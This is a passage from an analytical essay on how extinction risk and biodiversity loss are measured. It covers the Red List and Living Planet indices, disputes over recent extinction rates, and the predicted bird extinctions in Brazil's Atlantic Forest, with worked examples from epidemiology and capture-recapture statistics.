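The index is 1 if every species is of Least Concern and 0 if every species is extinct. In a group of 100 species with roughly the mix found among birds and mammals, 76 might be of Least Concern, 9 Near Threatened, 9 Vulnerable, 4 Endangered and 2 Critically Endangered. The weights then add up to 47, and the index is 0.906.

Small changes in this formula can make the same trend look very different. The original version compared the increase in threat with the total threat at the start, and under it the index for birds fell by 7 per cent between 1988 and 2004. The present version compares the increase with the threat score if every bird were extinct. Under this version, the index fell by 0.49 per cent between 1988 and 2008, although the birds had not recovered in between.

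The usual weights also treat every step between categories as equal. Two species moving from Least Concern to Near Threatened lower the index twice as much as one Critically Endangered species going extinct. The index reasonably summarizes whether more species are moving toward extinction than away from it, but it does not give a number of extinctions.

### From categories to extinction rates

To forecast extinctions, researchers need a probability for each category. The IUCN's criteria suggest one for each threatened category: a 50 per cent chance of extinction within ten years for Critically Endangered species, 20 per cent within twenty years for Endangered ones, and 10 per cent within a century for Vulnerable ones. (For the first two, the real rule uses a number of generations if that is longer.) Forecasters then usually assume that the yearly risk stays constant. *Frugivore-fruit size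 relationships between palms and mammals*, a study of what might happen to fruit-eating mammals, uses the standard formula

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

where P is the probability of extinction within t years and r is the yearly extinction rate. A 50 per cent chance in ten years makes r about 0.069. Over a century, the chance of survival is then 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in a thousand.

*Converting Endangered Species Categories to Probabilities of Extinction for Phylogenetic Conservation Prioritization* (Mooers, Faith and Maddison, 2008) compared this conversion with a gentler one that doubles the risk with each step up in category. The table gives the paper's probabilities, and the last row applies them to the mix of birds and mammals above.

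| Category | Share of species | IUCN thresholds, 50 years | IUCN thresholds, 100 years | IUCN thresholds, 500 years | Doubling rule, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 76% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Near Threatened | 9% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Vulnerable | 9% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| Endangered | 4% | 42% | 67% | 99.6% | 20% |
| Critically Endangered | 2% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% | 40% |
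| Expected loss, all species | | 4.1% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Over a century the two conversions give similar totals, 5.7 and 4.9 per cent, but they spread the losses differently across threat categories. More than 80 per cent of the losses under the IUCN thresholds are Endangered or Critically Endangered species, whereas about 40 per cent of those under the doubling rule are species of Least Concern, because there are so many of them. The IUCN gives no probability for the two safest categories, so Mooers and colleagues had to supply their own. They also tried a deliberately pessimistic set of probabilities that gave even Least Concern species a 20 per cent chance of extinction. That would raise the total to 32 per cent, with nearly half of the losses among Least Concern species.

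The thresholds look much too high compared with recorded extinctions. There are about 17,000 species of birds and mammals. If 2 per cent are Critically Endangered and half of those die out within ten years, about 170 species should be lost each decade from this category alone. Heywood and Stuart put known losses at about one a year, or ten a decade. Conservation and delays in declaring species extinct account for some of the difference, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of 17.

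A more likely reason is that few species are categorised by a calculated probability of extinction. Most qualify because their population has fallen or their range is small, and a species that has lost 80 per cent of a large population may still have many thousands of individuals. According to the study of fruit-eating mammals, its highest probabilities may be too high for this reason, because it applies the same risk to every species in a category, however the species qualified. Threat categories are much better at ranking species by risk than at predicting how many will die out by a given date.

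### Threatened birds on South-East Asian islands

In 1997 Thomas Brooks, Stuart Pimm and Nigel Collar used threat categories to test the species–area relationship. They used the relationship to calculate how many endemic birds deforestation in the Philippines and Indonesia should eventually eliminate, and compared the results with the number of endemic birds already listed as threatened. *Threat from deforestation to montane and lowland birds and mammals*, a follow-up by Brooks, Pimm and colleagues, reports that the two sets of totals broadly agreed and describes the threatened totals as "independently derived".

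The two totals were only partly independent, because both depend on forest loss. Assessors consider birds one at a time, and the Red List criteria don't include a species–area curve or a value of z. But nobody has repeatedly counted most forest birds in Indonesia, so assessors often have to infer a population decline from the amount of forest lost. If they listed every bird that had lost more than a set share of its forest, the islands with the most clearing would have the most threatened birds, even if every species were coping well in the remaining forest.

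Finding more threatened birds where more forest has been lost is therefore weak support for the equation. The match in numbers is stronger support, because assessors who followed the forest maps could easily have listed twice or half as many species. But the equation predicts extinctions and the list contains species at risk, so the totals agree only if practically every threatened bird eventually dies out and no other bird does. With the IUCN thresholds and the global mix of categories, 100 threatened species would mean about 37 extinctions in a century and 63 in five centuries.

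A better test would wait to see what happens on the same islands. If the equation is right, threatened birds should keep disappearing from the most heavily cleared islands, even where clearing has stopped. Direct counts of the birds would also help, because they could contradict the forest maps.

### What the Living Planet Index averages

Population trends respond sooner than threat categories. The best-known measure of these trends is the Living Planet Index, which the conservation charity WWF publishes with the Zoological Society of London. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022 in monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. Because this figure is an average across populations, it does not measure the share of the world's animals that were lost.

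To calculate the index, researchers divide each population's size in one year by its size the year before. They then average the logarithms of these ratios (a geometric mean), so that one population doubling cancels out another halving. They do this within each species, then across species, and then across larger groups and regions, giving more weight to those with more species. Finally, they multiply the yearly averages together, starting from a value of 1 in 1970.

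Suppose nine populations grow by 10 per cent and a tenth falls by 99 per cent. An index based on the geometric mean of the ten populations falls by 31 per cent. If the nine growing populations began with 10,000 animals each and the tenth with 100, the index falls by the same amount even though there are now almost 9,000 more animals than before.

Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50 per cent of the 35,803 populations in the new edition declined, 43 per cent increased and 7 per cent were stable. The average decline can still be 73 per cent because the declines were proportionally larger than the increases, and because some populations count for much more than others in the average.

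The headline figures from different editions don't form a trend either. The index showed a 69 per cent decline in the 2022 edition, and 73 per cent in both 2024 and 2026. Ritchie explains that almost none of this difference comes from changes in animal populations over the past few years. Each edition recalculates the index back to 1970 with a different set of populations. Since 2024 the index has left out non-native species, and the latest edition has 38 per cent more African species than the one before.

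Weighting has a larger effect. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports an average decline from 1970 to 2012 of 58 per cent when groups and regions are weighted by their number of species, and 20 per cent without weights. The weights are justified because ecologists have monitored far more populations in Europe and North America than in the tropics. But they also give a lot of influence to a few tropical populations, which researchers may have chosen to study because those populations were in trouble.

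Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, went through the index's computer code step by step. They cite an earlier finding that removing the populations with the steepest declines, less than 3 per cent of the total, turns the overall decline into an increase. In their own most striking example, a single declining population of adders, a kind of viper, was the only one representing land reptiles and amphibians across Europe, northern Asia and North Africa from 1974 to 1977. Removing its four records changed the final value of the index for land vertebrates in that region from 17 per cent below its 1970 level to 72 per cent above it. The current database marks this population as no longer used in the global index, but other groups still depend on a single population in some years.

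They also found problems in two kinds of data:

- **Counts of zero.** The logarithm of zero does not exist, so the method adds 1 per cent of the population's average size to every count. A population that disappears then looks like one that has fallen about a hundredfold, and a different choice of constant would give a different fall. Removing the zeros changed the overall decline from 67 to 48 per cent.
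- **Populations with very few counts.** Suppose a stable population has three animals, and one pair of surveys finds three and then five, while another finds three and then one. The errors are the same size, but the geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, a fall of a quarter in a population that hasn't changed.

Removing the zeros is debatable, because some are real disappearances, which are surely among the losses people most want to know about. Toszogyova and colleagues sensibly suggest analysing disappearances separately, but an index without them leaves out part of the harm. They also say the true situation could be worse than the corrected index shows. When people turn a forest into a plantation, usually nobody has counted the animals beforehand, and nobody returns to record that they are gone.

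Populations shrink before species disappear, so *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* defends the index as an early warning. But a given decline does not correspond to a fixed number of extinctions. In Halley and Pimm's simulation of British birds, most species survived the loss of almost all individual birds. A much smaller decline could eliminate more species if it fell entirely on species with one small population each.

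### Local losses and global extinctions

Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2022), in *Circling the drain*, argue that the real crisis is the disappearance of populations, not the number of extinct species, because people depend on the plants and animals where they live. A farmer whose local bees have died gains nothing from the survival of the same species 500 kilometres away. Dirzo and colleagues describe a species as a patchwork of populations. First some of these shrink, then a few disappear and the range contracts, and the species is extinct only when the last one is gone.

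The percentage of local populations lost can't be treated as the percentage of species lost, because a species' risk of extinction depends on how many populations it has and whether they face the same threat. If a species has only one population, and that population has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing, the species has a 50 per cent chance of extinction. If it has ten such populations and their fates are independent, the chance of losing them all is about one in a thousand. But if one disease or heatwave would kill either all ten or none, the chance is 50 per cent again.

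Climate warming tends to eliminate populations at the hottest edge of a species' range first, and the species may survive, or even spread, at the cooler edge. Plants confined to the highest summits have no cooler ground to spread to. The same number of local losses could therefore leave a widespread lowland plant safe and a summit plant close to extinction.

### Do past extinctions predict future ones?

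Forecasters can avoid proxies by projecting the record of actual extinctions into the future. Kristen Saban of Harvard and John Wiens of the University of Arizona tested whether this works, using 912 plant and animal species that went extinct in the past 500 years. Extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have slowed since, according to the University of Arizona's account of the study, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025).

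Most of these extinctions happened in places unlike those where species are now threatened. Nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and almost a quarter of the island losses were in Hawaii, according to Mongabay. Three-quarters of the extinct continental species lived in fresh water. Island species died out mostly because people brought rats, pigs, goats and other animals that ate them or competed with them. Most species now listed as threatened live on continents, where the main danger is habitat destruction.

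Saban and Wiens also found that a group's past extinction rate is only weakly related to the share of its species now under threat. They conclude that past extinctions are a poor guide to future ones, and Wiens regards current threat categories as probably the best hint available. The mismatch alone can't show which is the better guide, because it would also appear if the categories were wrong. But the causes of extinction have changed, which supports their interpretation. For example, there is no good reason to expect the rate at which logging will eliminate beetles in Borneo to follow the rate at which rats killed off flightless island birds.

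Past extinctions could understate future ones for the same reason. Stolte reports that Saban and Wiens found no evidence of increasing extinction from climate change over the past 200 years. (Mongabay says the same in one passage but elsewhere lists climate change among the causes that have increased.) Wiens nevertheless told Science News, in *A sixth mass extinction?*, that climate change could well eliminate 30 or 40 per cent of all species in the next hundred years, a forecast that can't come from the extinction record.

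Wiens and Saban had reached similar conclusions about whole genera in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. They found that 102 genera have died out since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of those with at least one assessed species. Of the extinct genera, 76 per cent lived only on islands, although only about 20 per cent of the world's plant and animal species do. More than half were birds or mammals, partly because taxonomists put fewer than five species in the average bird or mammal genus and more than fourteen in the average amphibian genus. Losing a few species is therefore more likely to eliminate a genus of birds than one of frogs.

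The genus study was a reply to Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who argued in 2023 that genera of land vertebrates were disappearing at a "rapidly accelerating" rate and that this was "destroying the conditions that make human life possible". Ceballos and Ehrlich plotted the cumulative number of extinct genera, century by century. A cumulative total can keep rising even when the yearly rate is dropping. Wiens and Saban counted losses in each decade and found the most extinctions in the 1870s, the 1890s and the first decade of the 1900s.

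The extinction rate is higher than it was in 1700 and, for genera at least, lower than in 1900, so the same record can show both an acceleration and a decline. Dirzo and colleagues note that 338 vertebrate species have gone extinct since 1500, about 60 per cent of them in the last 120 years. That works out at 1.7 a year recently and 0.3 a year before, a fivefold increase. But a period that starts around 1900 includes the peak, so the rate could have been falling for most of it.

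Ceballos and Ehrlich stood by their argument. Ceballos told Science News that the disagreement was largely semantic, and Ehrlich said that counting species "doesn't mean a damn thing" if only small populations of insects remain. Ehrlich's point is a fair defence of measuring abundance, but it doesn't show that extinctions of genera are accelerating or connect the loss of island genera with the collapse of civilisation. Wiens and Saban say the 2023 study gave no evidence for that connection.

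The label "mass extinction" adds to the confusion. In *Are We in a Sixth Mass Extinction?*, Bocchi, Bokulich and colleagues explain that palaeontologists have defined a mass extinction by the number or proportion of groups lost, either in total or per unit of time. The rate over 500 years can be high while the proportion lost so far is small. Rates also tend to look higher over short periods than over the millions of years that fossils cover, so comparisons with the background rate are unreliable.

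### Why recorded extinctions slowed down

The slowdown could mean that people are doing less harm, that recording has fallen behind, or that conservation is working. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of conservation by estimating how many species would have died out without it.

*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* estimates that at least 31 bird extinctions were prevented over the previous century. Bolam and colleagues asked experts about individual species and estimated that birds and mammals would have died out 2.9 to 4.2 times as fast without conservation, which would mean that conservationists prevented between two-thirds and three-quarters of the extinctions that would otherwise have happened. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* considers this almost certainly too low, because Bolam's team included only clear cases and left out species that people had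 helped before they became very rare. The estimate could also be too high, because experts may overestimate how likely a species was to die out. Critically Endangered species die out far less often than the IUCN thresholds imply, and rescue work can't explain all of the difference.

*Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) gives a much larger figure for the United States, estimating that the Act has prevented about 291 extinctions since 1973, or more than six a year. The Red List averages about two documented extinctions a year worldwide. The Act does protect many plants and invertebrates whose extinction would probably go undocumented. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly protected species would otherwise have died out. The losses the study reports are better documented. Four species have definitely died out after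 receiving protection, and another 22 possibly have.

The Red List Index suggests a smaller effect from conservation. Without it, the index for birds would have fallen by 0.58 per cent between 1988 and 2008 instead of 0.49 per cent. This is compatible with the estimate by Bolam and colleagues, because the index includes every species that moves into a higher-risk category, while conservationists concentrate on the species closest to extinction. Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, found that animals whose status had improved were typically at high risk beforehand and had small ranges. Almost all of them had benefited from some conservation work, but six times as many species had deteriorated as had improved. Conservation seems quite good at preventing extinction but much less good at preventing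 the declines that lead to it.

Even the rarest animals often get no direct help. *Inevitable fates?* identified 147 bird and mammal species that had survived with fewer than 50 individuals in the wild at some point since 1950. Of the 141 it analysed, only 36 per cent had received direct action, such as predator control, captive breeding or moving animals to a safer place. For most of the others, direct action can't have determined whether they survived.

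Recording delays, such as the thirty years it took to list the slender-billed curlew as extinct, lower the count for recent decades. Wiens and Saban tested the effect of these delays by adding 37 genera that assessors consider possibly extinct. Rates were still highest around 1900, but those in some decades from the 1960s to the 2000s also looked relatively high, so the slowdown was less pronounced.

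Recording may also have exaggerated the peak. Wiens and Saban dated each extinction by the last record of the species, which for an obscure insect may be the only time anyone collected it. The Azores moth last caught in 1903 therefore counts as extinct in the 1900s, whether it disappeared in 1910 or 1990. As a result, a burst of museum collecting can look, decades later, like a burst of extinctions. Six of the ten extinct arthropod genera confined to islands come from the Seychelles, so a few collecting trips there could have shaped the curve for arthropods. This is less of a problem for birds, because people kept looking for them. But *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, which counted subspecies as well as species, found that bird extinctions had increased since the middle of the twentieth century, so even for birds the slowdown may depend on what researchers count.

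Each of the three explanations fits some parts of the century better than others. The extinction rate fell in the first half of the twentieth century, before most modern conservation programmes began and too early for the fall to be explained by assessors still waiting to confirm extinctions. For birds and mammals, the most plausible reason is that the species easiest to wipe out had already gone. Once rats have eliminated the birds that nest on the ground, the extinction rate falls even if the rats are still there. There is less harm in the sense that fewer species die out, but that doesn't mean the islands have become safer. Since about 1970, conservation and slow recording have both kept the count down. Conservation probably matters more for birds and mammals, which people watch and protect, and slow recording for insects and plants. Neither the early fall nor the later one provides much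 evidence about continental forests, where relaxation may take centuries.

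## Separating model error, delay and missed cases

Ecologists study model error, delay and missed extinctions separately, but the Red List combines all three in one number. The number of extinctions an observer should expect to find on record is:

expected count = projected eventual losses × share that has occurred by now × share of those on record

This is simple accounting, and ecologists have not published or tested it as a model. The first factor comes from a forecast such as the species–area relationship, and the second depends on how fast relaxation happens. The third is the detection probability, which falls when assessors are slow to list a species or when nobody ever described it.

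Suppose a model projects 1,000 eventual extinctions, 30 per cent of them have occurred, and assessors have recorded 20 per cent of those. The record should then contain 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 60 extinctions. If it contains only 30, at least one of the three figures is wrong, but many combinations of the three would give 30.

| Possible explanation | Eventual losses | Occurred | Recorded | Expected count | Lost without a record | Still to come |
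|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection twice too high | 500 | 30% | 20% | 30 | 120 | 350 |
| Delay longer than assumed | 1,000 | 15% | 20% | 30 | 120 | 850 |
| Recording worse than assumed | 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 30 | 270 | 700 |
| Projection too low, with longer delay and worse recording | 2,000 | 15% | 10% | 30 | 270 | 1,700 |

In the last row, the forecast was half as high as it should have been, although anyone comparing the forecast of 60 with the recorded 30 would probably call it exaggerated. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If species die out independently and the expected count is 60, the recorded count would fall below 45 only about one time in fifty.

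Statisticians call factors like these unidentifiable, because different values predict exactly the same data. If twice as many species are eventually lost but assessors record half as large a share, the recorded count is the same in every future year, so waiting for more extinctions would not distinguish the two cases. It could eventually distinguish a large, slow loss from a small, fast one, but that would take a very long time. Under exponential decay, 1,000 doomed species with a half-life of 200 years produce 67 extinctions in the first 20 years, and 2,000 with a half-life of 400 years produce 68. After a century the totals are still close, at 293 and 318.

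Prevented losses come off before the last step, because a rescued species never dies out:

expected count = (projected eventual losses × share due by now − losses prevented) × share on record

The effect of conservation on the number of recorded extinctions depends on which species are saved. Suppose conservationists save 50 of the 300 species due to be lost. If the extinctions of those 50 were as likely to be recorded as the rest, the expected count falls from 60 to 50. But people mostly rescue species they are already watching, and if assessors would have recorded all 50 extinctions, the count falls to 10.

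### When each factor is a range

Forecasters rarely know any of these factors precisely. Suppose the eventual losses are between 500 and 2,000, between 10 and 50 per cent of them have occurred, and assessors have recorded between 10 and 40 per cent of those. The expected number of recorded extinctions could then be anywhere from 5 to 400. With the same percentages, 30 recorded extinctions would imply between 150 and 3,000 eventual losses.

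These limits are too wide if the errors are independent, because the count would reach them only if every factor were at its extreme at once. Treating each range as a 95 per cent range on a logarithmic scale narrows the expected count to between about 13 and 160. However, the errors probably aren't independent. Rare species tend to die out early and are also the hardest to find, so when a high share of the losses has already occurred, the share recorded may be low. The count could then stay much the same while the true number of extinctions varied a great deal.

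Good evidence about a single factor can narrow the estimate of eventual losses considerably. If researchers could show that assessors record 20 per cent of extinctions, the range would shrink from 150–3,000 to 300–1,500. That evidence has to be independent of the count of recorded extinctions. Repeated surveys of the same habitat fragments could help estimate the delay, and species' discovery dates could help estimate the share of extinctions that assessors record.

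### The birds of the Atlantic Forest

Brazil's Atlantic Forest is the best-known case of predicted extinctions that didn't appear. It once covered 1.2 million square kilometres, of which about 12 per cent remains (Lees and Pimm, 2015, *Species, extinct before we know them?*). In 1999 Thomas Brooks, Joseph Tobias and Andrew Balmford counted 124 forest bird species found only in the region and predicted that deforestation would eliminate 51 of them. (The species–area equation gives 51 if 12 per cent of the forest is left and the exponent z is 0.25.) At the time, nobody had conclusively recorded the extinction of any of these species.

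Lomborg took the missing extinctions as a sign that people had exaggerated the biodiversity crisis, as Lees and Socolar recount in *Another wave of bird extinctions in the Americas?* (2016). Brooks, Tobias and Balmford offered three other explanations: the birds had adapted to the altered landscape, the vulnerable species had died out before anyone discovered them, or the extinctions were still to come.

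Several birds have disappeared since then. *Bird Extinctions in Brazil's Atlantic Forest and How They Can Be Prevented* (Develey and Phalan, 2021) concluded that people had probably driven between five and seven of the forest's bird species to extinction in the wild. The table combines that paper's list with the dates from Lees and Pimm.

| Bird | Described | Last reported in the wild | Global Red List | Brazil's own list |
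|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alagoas foliage-gleaner | 1983 | 2011 | Extinct | Extinct |
| Cryptic treehunter | 2014 | 2007 | Extinct | Extinct |
| Alagoas curassow | before 1960 | mid-1980s | Extinct in the Wild | Extinct in the Wild |
| Pernambuco pygmy-owl | 2002 | 2000 | Possibly extinct | Extinct |
| Glaucous macaw | before 1960 | 1951 | Possibly extinct | Extinct |
| Purple-winged ground-dove | before 1960 | 2007, without proof | Critically Endangered | Possibly extinct |
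| Kinglet calyptura | before 1960 | 1996, without proof | Critically Endangered | Critically Endangered |

*2025 Red List Changes for Lost Birds* (Mittermeier, 2025) describes no change for any of the seven in its summary of that year's update for species nobody has recently found.

These seven birds are not directly comparable with the predicted 51, because at most four of them could have been among the 124. Taxonomists described the treehunter and the pygmy-owl after 1999, and the macaw also lived outside the Atlantic Forest. Of the remaining four, assessors have listed only the foliage-gleaner as Extinct, so the like-for-like comparison is one documented extinction against 51 predicted.

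The case that the foliage-gleaner is extinct is fairly secure. According to BirdLife International's *Alagoas Foliage-gleaner Philydor novaesi* (2024), assessors considered the lack of records since 2011, searches by professional ornithologists, and the small, isolated fragments that remain. The treehunter is more complicated. Its discoverer, Juan Mazar Barnett, noticed that two of the six museum specimens labelled as foliage-gleaners were a different bird. The committee that classifies South America's birds has since declined to recognise it as a species. If the committee is right, the forest has lost one species rather than the two counted on the Red List.

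Experts disagree most about the ground-dove, a nomadic bird that depended on bamboo seeding over large areas. In 2015, Lees and Pimm's best guess was that it was extinct. They noted that none of the 20,112 photographers on WikiAves, a Brazilian birdwatching site, had documented it. But *Assessing the Extinction Probability of the Purple-winged Ground Dove* (Lees and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier calculation that gave it a 90 per cent chance of still existing. BirdLife International's *Purple-winged Ground Dove Paraclaravis geoffroyi* (2024) estimates a population of 50 to 249 mature birds. That estimate looks optimistic when there is no recent proof that the bird survives, but a small nomadic population would be very easy to miss.

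### Have the birds adapted?

Adaptation probably explains part of the shortfall. Develey and Phalan note that some of the endemic birds use regrowing forest, and that far more habitat may remain than the early forecasts assumed. Those forecasts used figures as low as 7.5 per cent for primary forest, whereas a more recent estimate for all remaining native vegetation is 28 per cent. The table shows how many of the 124 species the equation predicts would go extinct under each figure.

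| Habitat remaining | Predicted extinctions, z = 0.15 | Predicted extinctions, z = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 40 | 59 |
| 12% | 34 | 51 |
| 28% | 22 | 34 |

The higher figure is suitable for birds that can live in any patch of trees, but it is misleading for birds of the deep forest, because 73 per cent of the remaining forest lies within 250 metres of an edge. If that percentage also applies to the newer estimate, only about 7.6 per cent of the original area is still deep forest, almost the same as the old figure.

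The birds that disappeared were mostly specialists. The treehunter searched for food in bromeliads, plants that grow on tree branches, and the foliage-gleaner searched clusters of dead leaves. Regrowing forest is little use to such birds if it takes many decades to develop what they need. Adaptation is therefore a reasonable argument for lowering the forecast of 51, but not for expecting the remaining specialists to survive.

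### Did they die out before discovery?

Some birds very probably vanished unnoticed. By 1800, after three centuries of European settlement, taxonomists had described only 14 of the 215 endemic birds now known. They then described 111 more in two decades. A natural history published in 1648 shows a curassow, a large ground bird, with a yellow beak that matches no curassow now living in the northern part of the forest. It was either an unknown species or a lost population of a known one. The treehunter and the pygmy-owl nearly vanished unnoticed too, since taxonomists described each only after its last reported sighting.

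But this explanation can't account for much of the gap. All 124 species on the 1999 list were known, so the list excludes any bird that died out undiscovered. Such losses would matter only if the region had originally held more species and had already lost the most vulnerable. For the equation to be right with all 124 survivors safe, the original total would have to be about 211 (124 / 0.589), so about 87 forest birds would have had to disappear without anyone describing them. If the share of birds lost undiscovered was the same as in Singapore, the number would be about six.

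Local extinctions are much easier to overlook. *Overlooked Bird Extinctions in Semideciduous Atlantic Forests* (2024) found that many endemic birds had disappeared from inland forests in São Paulo state over the past century. Their abundance on the coast may have hidden the loss. These species still survive elsewhere, so they aren't counted in the 51, but each has fewer populations left.

### Are the extinctions still to come?

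The best evidence for delay is that the foliage-gleaner was alive when Brooks, Tobias and Balmford made their prediction and is now extinct. The losses are also concentrated where the model would predict them. Four of the seven missing species lived in the far northeast, where people have cleared about 95 per cent of the original forest and almost half of what remains is in fragments smaller than 10 hectares.

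Uezu and Metzger (2016), in *Time-Lag in Responses of Birds to Atlantic Forest Fragmentation*, measured the delay more directly in the interior of São Paulo state. Forest cover there fell from about 80 per cent in 1956 to 27.5 per cent in 1978 and under 18 per cent in 1984, then barely changed. They surveyed birds at 28 sites between 2003 and 2005 and compared the number of species with the forest shown on old and recent maps. For most groups of sensitive birds, the area of each patch in 1978 best predicted the number of species. Present-day isolation was the best predictor for tolerant birds, which suggests that tolerant birds had already adjusted.

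Uezu and Metzger call this a 25-year lag. They tested only the maps from 1965, 1978 and 2003, so they couldn't date the lag precisely, but the result suggests that sensitive birds had not fully adjusted to clearing that ended about twenty years earlier. As with the comparison of vertebrates and old forest maps by Liao and colleagues, a match with an older map doesn't show how many species will eventually disappear. The result also concerns only local losses.

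The Alagoas antwren, a small insect-eating bird of the northeastern forest, may be the next to go extinct. Vilela, Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *The Alagoas Antwren Myrmotherula snowi is in imminent danger of extinction*, searched every site where anyone had recorded it and found it only at Murici, a reserve in the state of Alagoas. The number of birds they detected there fell from 18 to 6 in seven years. In November 2026, Revista Amazônia's *Choquinha-de-alagoas, ave com só 12 indivíduos conhecidos no planeta* reported 12 known birds and four new chicks. The increase could reflect a recovery or better searching. The chance of detecting the species on a monthly visit ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.1, observers making six visits to an occupied site would miss it 53 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 they would miss it 2 per cent of the time.

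Delay would still have to account for much of the gap. Develey and Phalan list nine other Atlantic Forest birds as Critically Endangered, including one with a single known individual. If all nine died out and the seven missing birds were also extinct, the total would be 16, and some of those were not on the 1999 list. To reach 51, dozens of birds that are now in less danger would also have to die out. That may happen over centuries, but observations since 1999 don't show that it will.

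The original three explanations leave out conservation. *O mutum-de-alagoas sumiu da natureza há 40 anos* (Revista Amazônia, 2026) explains that hunting and clearing for sugar cane eliminated the Alagoas curassow from the wild, and that all the living birds descend from five kept in captivity. Conservationists began releasing them in 2019, and three more pairs reached a reserve in April 2026. Without those five birds, the like-for-like count would be two.

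The bookkeeping equation gives such a wide range for the expected number of recorded extinctions that this record can settle little. The projected losses range from 22 to 59. The nearest estimate of the share due by now comes from the Brazilian Amazon. Mongabay's *Still time to save most species in the Brazilian Amazon* (2012) reports a modelling study which found that 80 to 90 per cent of the predicted losses there had not yet occurred. Clearing in the Atlantic Forest is older, so 10 to 40 per cent seems a reasonable range for the share due there. The Red List may have recorded all the extinctions among the 124, or only one in three if the ground-dove and the calyptura are also gone. With one loss prevented, the expected count is between 0.4 and 23.

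One documented extinction is inside that range. Working backwards from it gives between 5 and 40 eventual losses, but chance affects counts this small too much to rule out the original 51. If 51 is right and only a tenth of those losses should have happened by now, the equation predicts as few as 1.4 documented extinctions, so finding one would not be surprising. The record is good evidence against the claim that clearing the forest caused no extinctions, but it is too weak to help much in choosing between 20 eventual extinctions and 50.

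Stouffer and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in the Amazonian fragments. They pointed out that a surplus of surviving birds could mean either that extinctions were delayed or that the birds were resilient, with opposite implications for the future. They decided not to calculate an expected number of losses, partly because they would have had to assume a slope for the species–area curve, and they learned more from repeated surveys.

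### Correcting for slow reports

Epidemiologists also have to interpret counts that arrive late. A patient may fall ill this week and enter the official figures two weeks later, so the latest weeks always look too low. To correct for this, epidemiologists use past cases to estimate what share of reports normally arrives within a given time, then divide the current count by that share:

estimated cases = reports so far / share normally reported by now

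| Week of illness | Reports so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks ago | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| Last week | 76 | 80% | 95 |
| This week | 45 | 50% | 90 |

The raw reports suggest that the outbreak has halved, while the corrected figures show a fall of only 10 per cent. The method works if reporting is about as fast as it used to be. A new computer system or an overwhelmed hospital changes the shares and makes the correction wrong.

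The same calculation could partly correct the Red List for slow listing. Assessors listed the treehunter as Extinct in 2019, 12 years after the last report, and the slender-billed curlew 30 years after its last report. But averaging the delays of recent listings would make the process look too fast, because the slowest cases aren't in the data yet. A species last seen in 2000, for example, can't yet have a delay longer than 26 years. Researchers need to allow for this cut-off when they estimate the shares. The method also corrects only for extinctions that assessors will eventually list, so it misses species that nobody ever described.

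Extinction debt is more like the time between infection and illness. In the 1980s, epidemiologists knew roughly how many people had developed AIDS and wanted to know how many had HIV, which usually causes no serious illness for years. They worked backwards from the diagnoses using the distribution of incubation times, a method called back-calculation. This required separate evidence about incubation, which came from patients for whom doctors knew the dates of both infection and illness, such as those infected by a blood transfusion. When new drugs began to delay the disease, epidemiologists had to adjust the method because fewer diagnoses no longer meant fewer infections.

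Ecologists don't have comparably good data on the delay before extinction. They know when people cleared many forests, but few species have died out under close observation, and those few may have died out unusually quickly. Nobody can tell in advance whether a bird species in a forest fragment will die out, whereas a doctor could eventually see whether an infected person became ill.

### Estimating a total from two lists

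Cases that never reach a particular record need a different method. If two organisations compile lists of the same kind of event, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many events both missed:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of cases on both, and N is the estimated total. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

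Suppose a hospital lists 200 road injuries in a town and the police list 150, with 60 on both lists. The hospital list contains 60 of the 150 police cases, or 40 per cent. If it also contains 40 per cent of all injuries, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. The two lists together cover 290 injuries, so about 210 are on neither.

The estimate depends on the lists being independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Severe cases usually break this assumption because they are more likely to be noticed and recorded on both lists. Suppose there are 500 injuries, 100 severe and 400 mild. The hospital records 90 per cent of the severe injuries and the police 80 per cent, but each records only 10 per cent of the mild ones.

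| | Hospital | Police | On both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 80 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild | 40 | 40 | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| All together | 130 | 120 | 76 | 205 | 500 |

Combining the two groups misses almost 60 per cent of the injuries, even though the lists are independent within each group. Estimating severe and mild injuries separately solves the problem here, provided that somebody has recorded the severity. But the estimate for mild injuries depends on only four people who appear on both lists. If, by chance, only two had appeared on both, the estimate would be 800, and with six it would be 267. Poor matching also makes the estimate too large, because a person whose name the police misspelled is counted as two people, which reduces the overlap.

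Brazil's missing birds show what happens when one list depends on the other's evidence. The national list has four of the seven as Extinct, and the global list has two, both of which are also on the national list. The formula gives 4 × 2 / 2 = 4, which suggests that the national list is complete. It would give that answer however many extinctions both lists had missed, because whenever one list contains the other, the estimate equals the length of the longer one. The assessors behind both lists read the same surveys and consult many of the same ornithologists. (The lists also ask slightly different questions, since a bird can be extinct in Brazil and survive elsewhere.)

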